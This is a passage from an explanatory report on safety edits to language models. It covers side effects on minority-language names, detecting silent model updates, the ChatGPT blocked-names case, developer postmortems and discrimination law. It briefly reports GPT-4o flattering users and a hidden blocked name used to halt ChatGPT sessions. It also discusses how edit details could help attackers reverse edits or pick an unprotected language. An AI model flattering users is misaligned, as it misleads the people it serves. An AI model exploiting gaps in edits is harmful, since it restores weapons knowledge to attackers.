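A value of 0 means no spillover, and 1 means that the edit degrades performance on the other texts as much as on the target. The Llama averages give log 2.4 / log 5.2, or about 0.5, for unrelated topics. The auditor uses 80 measurements of the two sets of texts, such as their lengths and the distance between their embeddings, without a trial run of the edit. Distance was the most useful measurement, and performance dropped more on closer texts.

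Su and colleagues first checked the auditor by leaving out each of nine topics in turn while training it, then ran a final test on a tenth topic they had kept aside. They tried three kinds of regression, and each row below reports the one that did best in the first check. The scores show how much of the variation the auditor explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

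| Model and unlearning method | Nine topics, each left out in turn | Tenth topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, negative preference optimisation | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The forecasts for UNDIAL stayed about as accurate on the new topic, but those for gradient ascent became much less accurate. There was only one final topic, so these figures could change a good deal with another.

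Su and colleagues recommend the auditor mainly for ranking edits by risk, but their evidence on ranking is inconsistent. For UNDIAL, they report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, where 1 means a perfect ranking. In a separate experiment on Llama, described as using the same procedure, the correlation is 0.59.

The auditor would probably not have flagged the problem with the portal. Two sets of housing forms that differ only in their surnames have almost the same length and almost the same embeddings, so the auditor would predict almost the same damage for both. It could help the developer choose between collections of weapons texts, but the developer would still have to test the names.

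### Predicting the side effects of steering

Developers can also check a steering direction for signs of likely losses before using it. If many other features lie close to that direction, the edit will probably disturb more of them.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether side effects can be predicted before a model is steered, using 300 autoencoder features in each of four models. Duan measured how crowded each feature's surroundings were, how often it was active alongside others and how directly it affected the next word, then used a regression on these measurements to predict how many other features would change when the model was steered. In a second test on new texts, Duan used the regression to choose features expected to steer cleanly and features expected not to, and compared the disturbance they caused relative to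 their effect on the output.

| Model | Rank correlation between forecast and result | Disturbance from features predicted to be clean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 13% lower |
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 4% lower, possibly by chance |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.38 | 4% lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 26% lower |

The forecasts are somewhat useful, most clearly for Llama, the largest of the four models. But the best single predictor differed between models. Crowding worked best for GPT-2, while for Pythia and Llama the best predictor of the spread of damage was the feature's direct effect on the next word. Gemma was the hardest to forecast, and one measure of how consistently its features steered was almost completely unpredictable. A developer would therefore have to steer a few hundred features in its own model and fit the regression to the results before relying on it.

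Duan also counted changes in other features, not mistakes a user would notice. A feature could shift slightly without affecting any name, or a single shift could ruin names from one language.

Crowding may also have an advantage. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that directions in crowded areas usually needed a weaker push to make a model refuse more requests. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.55 on one Gemma model but no stronger than −0.27 on Llama, and it disappeared among the features of Qwen3-8B that responded to steering. They left side effects for later work, so it's unclear whether the weaker push makes up for the closer neighbours.

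### Predicting which answers an update will break

After an update, a developer might also hope to spot individual broken answers and send those requests to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied this on five ordinary updates of open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

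The researchers compared several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the two versions rated the same text. The table shows how well the new model's confidence identified broken answers. Each score is the chance that this measure ranks a broken answer as riskier than an unbroken one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Only questions the old model got right | All questions |
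|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

The first column requires an answer key, which a working portal doesn't have. Without one, low confidence also flags questions that the old model already got wrong, which an update can't break. Comparing the two versions often gave a better warning on programming and sometimes on harder mathematics, but no single sign was best for every task and update. Combining signs rarely helped. The programming results are uncertain because each update broke only 10 to 17 HumanEval answers.

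Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had learned to answer.

This approach might suit a safety edit better, since the edit isn't supposed to improve the model's other answers and less is lost by going back to the unedited model. The developer would have to limit the fallback to harmless tasks such as reading names. The model might also be confident about a surname it has misread, and a check for low confidence would then miss the error.

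None of these forecasts comes close to replacing a test on real names.

### The objection that nobody can test every group

A test of 590 names in each of 40 languages needs 23,600 names. If speakers write and check them for an invented price of $2 per name, the total is $47,200, close to the $50,000 assumed earlier for the developer's name test. Running the test on both versions of the model would cost little by comparison, and the developer could reuse the list for its next release.

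The number of test items needed grows quickly when the developer divides the groups further. Forty languages, two scripts, three tasks and two kinds of surname make 480 combinations. To detect a 5-point fall in each, with a stricter correction for the larger number of tests, the developer would need about 800 items per combination, or 384,000 in all. *meval* (2025), which presents software for this kind of analysis, notes that some combinations will contain very few people. The software lets users set a minimum group size, which keeps the analysis manageable but leaves out the smallest groups.

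The objection is right about small losses in narrow groups, but it's a poor excuse for missing a loss like the portal's. Testing 40 names would have revealed that loss, and the test would have cost $80 for that language.

Statistical methods can improve estimates for groups with little data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates results for a small group partly from the results of other groups that share some of its characteristics. For instance, the estimate for double surnames from language A would draw on results for other double surnames and for other names from language A. The paper reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

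Using data from similar groups to estimate a group's loss works badly when that group is an exception. Suppose 20 forms show a loss of 40 points in language A, while similar languages lost 1 point. A method that gave equal weight to language A and the similar languages would estimate a loss of 20.5 points for language A. The developer should therefore publish the raw result next to the estimate.

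Customers can share the work too. *SureMap* (2024) shows how clients who buy the same model and test it on their own data can each use summary results from the others. This approach would suit the 500 councils because each sees only about two applicants a week from the affected group, too few to establish a pattern quickly, but together they see about 960.

### Staged release and complaints

If the developer can't test everything in advance, it can release the edit to a few customers first and monitor the results. Suppose it starts with 25 of the 500 councils. In a week they process about 4,800 forms, 48 of them from the affected group. If councils normally reject 5 percent of forms as incomplete, about 240 rejections would be expected. The faulty edit adds about 19, which is little more than the usual weekly variation. Within the affected group, rejections rise from two or three to more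 than 20. Monitoring therefore has to track the groups separately, as testing does.

Companies' experience supports monitoring but also shows its limits. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes, none of them edits to the model's internals, that made its programming tool worse in March and April 2026. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem with one of them, an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after release. Anthropic said users' reports helped it find and fix the faults, although it struggled at first to tell those reports from ordinary complaints. It promised broader tests and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

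A trial with a few users can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains how, in 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much. Its tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers had been concerned about a change in its tone and style.

A gradual release of a safety edit also gives the public little protection until the developer has replaced the old version everywhere an attacker could reach it, because someone looking for weapons knowledge will use whichever version still has it. To reduce this problem, the developer could apply the edit at once to its public chatbot, where anyone can ask anything, and move the councils over a few at a time, since an attacker could do very little through their portal.

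The portal will receive fewer complaints than Anthropic did, because programmers noticed that their tool had become worse and could send in examples, whereas an applicant sees only a rejected form. Privacy rules can also make losses harder to find. In his blog post *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's account of some earlier faults, which admitted that internal privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed.

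The councils could avoid both problems by counting their clerks' corrections. Whenever a clerk fixes a misread surname, the portal could record the language and the model version, and each council could send the developer weekly totals without any names.

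## Can users and outsiders tell that an edit was made?

If the developer doesn't find the loss, or finds it and doesn't disclose it, the council has to try to infer the cause from the rejected forms. To complain effectively, it needs to know when the model changed and preferably what the developer did to it. Few developers publish this in a form that an outsider can check.

### What developers publish about changes

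In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their own models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. They call a change silent if it affects users and the developer doesn't publicly link it to a named version and date. By that definition, the portal's update would still be silent if the developer announced version 4.2 but didn't mention the edit.

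They scored each developer on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere scored 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

The answers to particular questions say more about the portal than the totals do.

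| Practice | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can stay on | 5 |
| States which version a general name currently stands for | 2 |
| Points out safety-related changes in the changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1 |
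| Lets outsiders match the model in service to its published tests | 0 |

Most of these developers test for safety and publish results, but outsiders can't confirm that the results describe the model now answering requests. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic received partial credit for naming a fixed version, but customers still have to trust the version label returned with each answer.

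Changelogs covered new models and prices better than changes to existing models. Only three or four developers described changes in a version's behaviour (the paper gives both figures).

Users can also miss an edit when their software requests a model by a general name, because the developer can change which version that name refers to. Over nineteen months, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek listed these in its release notes, but a council whose software requested "deepseek-chat" would have received each new model automatically. If the housing portal had requested version 4.1 by its fixed name, the edit would have reached it only when the council chose to upgrade or the developer withdrew the old version, and the council could have tested its forms first.

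Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, companies that run models made by others, on four separate questions. Six hosts scored 3 out of 4 and Fireworks AI scored 2. The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and Amazon's Bedrock planned to offer Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. A safety edit could reach a host's customers months late. Until then, their applicants would be spared the degraded service, but the dangerous knowledge would remain available.

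One author did all the scoring, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the developers independently. The study also used only public evidence, so a developer that warned its customers privately would get no credit. A low score therefore shows that outsiders can't check a developer's practice, though the practice itself may be better.

### Detecting a change without the developer's help

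Outsiders can detect that a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the models' probabilities for possible next tokens. By comparing the averages over time, they detected even a single step of further training in small open models. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, return these probabilities.

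*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its answers. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely start to the answer. With deliberate randomness switched off, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes begins with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which it always begins with the same token.

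For each check, the researchers sampled five such prompts three times each. If nothing has changed and the tie is exact, three samples agree by chance with a probability of

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

The chance that this happens on all five prompts at once is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, assuming the samples are independent. After a change that breaks all five ties, it happens every time. (The researchers used a slightly more flexible measure, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.)

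Researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. They could match only one of the eight with certainty to a public changelog. In that changelog, the host Together AI said it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per service a year.

A council could learn the date of nearly any change to its model for the price of a cup of coffee. It wouldn't learn the cause, because new hardware or a software update can change the test result as easily as a safety edit. The test might also miss a gated edit, since a short random prompt would rarely activate it. To find out who lost service, the council would still need to keep a set of forms with names from each language it serves and run them again whenever the test detected a change.

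A university or charity that wanted to do this for many models might breach the developers' terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage benchmarking. Cohere, which scored well for transparency, bans use for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for outsiders who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

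### Would the proposed triggers catch the portal's fault?

Existing rules often require developers to report "material" or "substantial" changes but don't specify how large a change has to be. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more specific triggers, though they don't set exact thresholds.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
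| Behavioural drift | A large enough shift in the answers to a big, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

The capability trigger would probably go off in the portal case, but only because the edit lowered the model's score on hazard questions, as intended. If the benchmarks include those questions, the drop should exceed any sensible threshold. The developer would then have to repeat its safety evaluation, which would cover weapons and refusals rather than surnames. General-knowledge scores barely changed, so they wouldn't set off the trigger or reveal the fault.

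Whether the drift trigger detects the fault depends on which prompts are in the fixed set. If the set includes names from language A as rarely as the portal's forms do, the fault changes only 0.4 percent of answers. Kübler and colleagues found a larger difference between two runs of the same unedited model, so a threshold loose enough to ignore that noise would miss the fault. One suggested measure of drift, whether the model still produces output in the required format, would also miss it, because half a surname still meets the format requirements of the name field.

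The edit may have enough other side effects to set off the drift trigger, but the updated documentation would then probably describe those effects rather than the misread names. To catch those errors, the developer would have to measure drift separately for each language, which would make a change in 40 percent of one language's answers hard to overlook.

The component trigger wouldn't apply, since its list doesn't include edits to the weights or activations. Abraham and Bucknall concentrated on the parts around the model because current rules already focus on the model itself. A developer that blocked weapons requests with a classifier would have to disclose it, while one that used unlearning for the same purpose would not, unless another trigger applied. The omission would oddly penalise the use of classifiers, which are usually easier for users to notice and for the developer to reverse.

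The gap is easy to close by extending the trigger to any deliberate change to the weights or activations meant to reduce a risk. It would then apply however small the average effect, and the council could compare the date of the edit with the date its rejections began to rise. The council still wouldn't know which names were failing unless the developer had tested them.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers could tune their models to the tests that the triggers rely on and let behaviour outside those tests drift. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones. A secret list of names held by a language association would serve the same purpose.

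### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that whenever ChatGPT had to write the name "David Mayer", it broke off, displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the same thing happened with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards set off the error too.

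Others found the same block on Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed it. The dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's reporters first noticed the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, more than a year before the public paid attention.

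The blocks also affected people who happened to share a blocked name. Hundreds or thousands of people are probably called David Mayer, and Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

On 3 December, OpenAI told the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that it was working on a fix. ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again that day. The five other names stayed blocked, and OpenAI didn't answer questions about the cause from Ars Technica or from The Independent for its article *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

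The Independent also put the question to ChatGPT, which suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". Nothing suggests that the model had any information about the filter, so an applicant who asked the housing portal why it had misread a name would probably not get a reliable answer either.

Ars Technica attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter that stops an answer containing a listed name before it reaches the user. The names worked normally through OpenAI's API, which suggests that the underlying model could still process them. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica was speculating about the reasons, as everyone else was. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the Hood settlement and was meant to prevent false claims about people. OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed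 the whole account, but in every version the cause was an output filter, not a safety edit.

It is still the closest public case to the housing portal. A measure apparently meant to prevent harm took service away from bystanders because of their names, and the developer did not announce the measure or its side effects. The people affected had to work out the pattern themselves, and the developer corrected one mistake without explaining the rest.

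Unlike the housing applicants, ChatGPT users faced an obvious error that anyone could reproduce by typing a name. If ChatGPT had instead changed "David Mayer" to "David Meyer", I doubt anyone would have connected the complaints so quickly. OpenAI could also restore the service by deleting one entry from a list, which isn't possible after unlearning.

### How developers have explained bad updates

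OpenAI gave a much fuller explanation a few months later, when it withdrew the update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. It published a short explanation that week and a longer one on 2 May. Several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial but had probably caused the problem in combination. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known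 limitations.

OpenAI didn't estimate how many people had been affected. Its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but that includes all users.

Anthropic was slower to explain a series of faults in August and September 2025 but gave more numbers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that on 5 August the company's systems started sending about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, two days later, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

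Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its public status page, described two of the faults on 9 September and said one had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Customers learned of the 16 percent peak only from the full report on 17 September, 43 days after the misrouting began. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that numerous user complaints led to the discovery, because internal checks hadn't caught the faults right away.

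According to the full report, about 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI the peak was below 0.0004 percent. Misrouting also tended to persist, so someone who got one bad answer was likely to get more in the same conversation. A single average would have hidden how concentrated the fault was among certain users and how rare it was elsewhere.

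On 23 April 2026, Anthropic explained three changes that had made Claude Code worse, the first of them made seven weeks earlier. One change reduced how long the model thought by default, and Anthropic had announced it in the product at the time. The other two were a software bug and an instruction to keep answers short. The company also reset usage limits for all subscribers that day. The reset was simple and quick, but it gave the same benefit to people who had lost days of work and people who had noticed nothing. When Fortune (2026) asked about the complaints, Anthropic rejected any suggestion that it hadn't been transparent and said it had documented the causes in full.

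| Case | What users heard at the time | Later explanation | Number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in ChatGPT, 2024 | Nothing | A short statement to a newspaper, about one name | Not given |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Little, and no proactive announcement | A short post within days and a full one after a week | Not given |
| Faults in Claude, 2025 | Nothing at first | A notice after five weeks and a full report after six | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, and about 30% of Claude Code users |
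| Changes to Claude Code, 2026 | A notice about one of three changes | A full report after seven weeks | Not given |

None of these accounts gives figures by language or any other user group. Anthropic's breakdown by platform shows that a company can identify who was affected when it can trace a fault through its own systems. Misread surnames leave no such trace, so they would be much harder to count. The cases are also skewed towards faults that many people noticed, because a company has little reason to write a report on a loss that nobody has complained about.

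In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how a developer decides whether a model is too dangerous. The developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes. Counting vague mentions, such as those that named only the type of commitment, lowered the figure to 30 percent. Developers failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

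These figures depend on many judgements about what counts as a material change. A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person coded independently. Still, the pattern is plausible. Accounts that listed more separate items left fewer changes unidentified, which is directly useful for an edit record.

Zhu distinguishes justifying a change from listing what changed. "We reduced the model's knowledge of weapons to protect the public" is a justification. The council needs a list of what changed, including details such as the before-and-after scores for each language in the draft edit record.

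### Does disclosure help people misuse the model?

Most of what the applicants need from an edit record isn't useful for building a weapon. A developer might still refuse to publish the record, arguing that it would help attackers, but this is a serious objection only to publishing some of the details.

| Information | Use to people who lost service | Use to an attacker | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
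| Date, version and general purpose of the edit | Shows when to look for new failures | Small | Everyone |
| Results by language on ordinary tasks | Shows who needs help | Very small | Everyone |
| Layer, direction and strength setting | None | Large if the weights are public, otherwise small | An auditor |
| Texts used for unlearning | Little, though they may explain the loss | Large, if they contain hazardous details | An auditor |
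| Dangerous requests that still work | None | Very large | An auditor or regulator |

The details of the method matter most for open-weight models, where they could help someone reverse the edit, as Samanta and colleagues partly did in their toy networks. Knowing which layer was edited would help much less to an attacker who can only send requests to a hosted model, because they have no access to its activations.

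Hiding the existence of an edit provides little protection. Outsiders can detect a change for pennies, and an attacker can ask a dangerous question and see whether the answer has got worse. Anthropic and Moonshot both announced that they had limited their models' hacking skills, and apparently neither thought that disclosing this would defeat the purpose. If a developer publishes the date of an edit, attackers learn that earlier versions lack it, so the developer has a reason to restrict access to those versions first.

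Publishing results by language can reveal gaps in protection as well as lost service. The developer can safely report that the model now misreads names from language A. But if the model still explains how to build the weapon in language B, publishing that would show attackers which language to use, so the developer should keep it confidential until it has closed the gap. A single table of performance by language could easily include both kinds of result.

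Even a list of service failures can be misused. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image containing "David Mayer" in barely legible text could stop a ChatGPT session without the user knowing why. Ars Technica added that website owners could use a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading their pages. In the housing portal, a saboteur would gain very little from learning about the fault, because it damages only forms that contain the affected names. Publishing the fault with a warning to check those forms would probably prevent far more harm than it would cause.

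Explaining a measure can also expose the person it was meant to protect. In a forum discussion titled *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, one participant argued that OpenAI had indirectly revealed a privacy request by confirming that it had a tool for hiding names and then declining to say whether such a request caused the error. The participant proposed consistently refusing to confirm or deny. That may be right for a filter aimed at one person, but it would be a poor reason to withhold results about a language with thousands of speakers, none of whom asked for the edit.

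A confidential report can cover whatever is too dangerous to publish. The developer could give an auditor or regulator the full method, the training texts and the remaining gaps in protection, and publish the edit's purpose, its date and the losses in service. The European code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar arrangement, under which developers who sign it send each update to their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

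Confidential reporting can't replace public reporting. A regulator may know for months that names from language A are failing, but a clerk who doesn't know will keep rejecting the forms. Regulators who specialise in dangerous capabilities may also pay little attention to errors with surnames. The auditor should therefore also check the published results.

An auditor could also confirm that the tested model is the one in service. The host Replicate identifies each model it runs by a content hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as evidence that developers could link their tests to the model in service if they chose to. Publishing a hash reveals nothing useful about the edit, but a customer can't calculate the hash of a model on someone else's servers. An auditor with access to those servers could calculate it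 at unannounced times. If the developer uses steering, the hash has to cover the steering directions and settings too, because the weights are the same with the edit on or off.

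## Who is answerable under existing law?

Suppose the council finds that its rejections rose in the week the model changed, and that most of the extra rejections involve names from language A. Legal responsibility depends on where the council is and what kind of loss the applicant claims. In the UK and the EU, the applicant's best claim is against the council, for discrimination. A claim against the developer who made the edit is much harder, because AI-specific laws mostly make developers answerable to regulators and business customers.

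The court decisions below concern other technologies, such as face recognition and electricity meters, so applying them to a safety edit involves some guesswork.

### Indirect discrimination by the council

The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) explain that indirect discrimination occurs when a policy that applies to everyone particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic, such as race. Under section 19 of the UK Act, the applicant would have to show that the council applies a practice to everyone, that it puts their group at a particular disadvantage, and that they suffered that disadvantage. The council is then liable unless it can show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

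The practice here is letting the portal read names and marking a form incomplete when the records don't match. The disadvantage would be easy to show, since 40 of the 100 applicants with language A names fail and almost nobody else does.

The Act protects race, which it defines to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, but it does not protect language or surname. The applicant must therefore connect names from language A with one of these aspects of race. In *Mandla v Dowell Lee* (1983), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, treated a long shared history and a distinct culture as essential to an ethnic group, and a common language as relevant but not essential. Most minority-language communities would probably pass that test. Several peoples who share the language can still count as one racial group, because the Act allows a racial group to consist of more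 than one distinct group.

Since January 2024, people outside the group can also claim if they suffer substantively the same disadvantage. Someone who took a language A surname by marriage could therefore sue too.

Applicants don't have to explain what caused the fault. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a civil service test that older and ethnic minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. It held that claimants need to show the disadvantage but not the reason for it. Applicants would therefore not have to prove whether the edit or something else in the update caused the misreadings, which is the hardest factual question in the case, and their claim would be just as strong if the model had always misread their names.

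Section 19 also doesn't excuse a council that didn't know about the problem. But if the discrimination was unintentional, a court must consider other remedies before it awards damages. That may suit the applicants, who probably want their places in the queue back more than they want money.

### Does the safety aim justify the loss?

The developer's aim of keeping weapons knowledge away from attackers is legitimate, but it may justify the edit without justifying the council's decision to reject forms that nobody has checked. The council would have to defend its own practice, most likely on grounds of speed and cost.

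Courts weigh the disadvantage against the aim and consider whether a less harmful method would have worked. Once the council knows which names fail, a clerk can check the 100 forms with those names for $250 a year, at a hypothetical $2.50 each, so a court seems unlikely to accept the rejections as proportionate. Before the council knows, it would have to check all 10,000 forms, for $25,000. That expense is a better excuse, though a test with 40 names would have cost only $80.

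The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 sets a similar test and covers services available to the public, including housing. It doesn't cover different treatment based on nationality, so the applicant has to rely on racial or ethnic origin. A surname alone may not be enough. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth doesn't establish ethnic origin without other evidence, such as language or culture.

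An earlier ruling by the same court, *CHEZ* (2015), comes closer to a safety edit. To stop tampering, a Bulgarian electricity company mounted the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, too high for customers to read, while elsewhere it mounted them below two metres. The woman who brought the case ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma. The court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims, but held that the company could justify the practice only if no less restrictive measure would work and the disadvantage to residents wasn't excessive. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

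The electricity company served its customers directly, as a developer does when it runs a public chatbot. If the chatbot began to garble names in language A, the developer itself would have to justify the edit, and a record that it had compared the edit with a classifier would be useful evidence for one side or the other.

### The duty to check, and the right to a correct name

The *Equality Act 2010* also requires British public bodies to consider the need to eliminate discrimination when they carry out their work. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty by using face recognition without trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court did not find that the software was biased.

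By the same reasoning, a council that installs a new version of the model without testing any names could be in breach even if the model reads them all correctly. The council couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that the developer had published nothing.

Data protection law gives applicants in the UK and the EU a narrower right. The council must keep personal data accurate and correct mistakes when someone asks. In 2019, the Brussels Court of Appeal held that a bank customer was entitled to have their name spelled with its accent, despite the cost of changing the bank's old computer system, which couldn't produce one. An applicant could likewise insist that the council record their whole surname. Correcting the record doesn't restore the lost place, but people can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach.

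### Can the applicant reach the developer?

The Equality Act's rules on services apply to whoever provides the service to the public, which in the portal's case is the council. The Act also forbids knowingly helping someone else to discriminate. A developer might break this rule if it knew that version 4.2 misread names in language A and supplied it to councils without telling them. A developer that never ran the test would have a better defence, so the rule gives developers an unfortunate reason not to test.

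American courts have gone somewhat further in allowing claims against suppliers. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that people can sue for disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination, under the Fair Housing Act, which covers race and national origin. The claimant has to show that a particular policy caused the disparity. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, rental applicants sued a company whose scores landlords used to screen tenants. A federal judge let the housing claims proceed in 2023, although the landlords made the final decisions. The company settled for about $2.3 million in 2024. That year another judge allowed a job applicant to sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen candidates.

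Neither case established that the supplier had discriminated. Both companies also sold tools designed for the decisions in dispute, whereas the portal's developer sells a general model that the council uses for housing. A court could easily find the developer's connection to the housing decisions too remote.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order can't repeal the Fair Housing Act or stop applicants from suing under it. It matters more for the Civil Rights Act of 1964 rules that bind recipients of federal money, because only the agencies can enforce the disparate-impact part of those rules. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce it.

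### Consumer law protects subscribers, not applicants

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), the Digital Content Directive, has rules on changes to a digital service, but they help neither the council nor the applicant. The directive protects consumers, defined as natural persons acting outside any trade, business or profession, which rules out the council. Member states may extend the protection to others, such as charities and small firms. Otherwise the council's rights against the developer depend on its contract, where it can demand notice of edits, test results by language and continued access to the old version.

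The applicant is a natural person but pays nothing. Directive 2019/770 can still apply to people who provide personal data instead of money, but not if the supplier uses the data only to provide the service, as the council presumably does. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, also exclude public services that only use digital means to communicate with people.

The directive does protect people who use the developer's chatbot privately. Suppose a member of a choir pays €20 a month for the chatbot and uses it to keep the membership list, on which most surnames come from language A. Article 19 lets the developer change the service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard, on these conditions:

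- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
- The developer informs the consumer clearly.
- If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the developer gives reasonable notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email, and explains the right to leave.

The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge. The developer can avoid this by letting the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost, but that version would still contain the weapons knowledge the edit was meant to remove.

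The recitals' examples of valid reasons include a new technical environment, a growing number of users and "other important operational reasons". Safety isn't among them, but the list is only illustrative, and a court would probably accept safety as a reason if the contract mentioned it.

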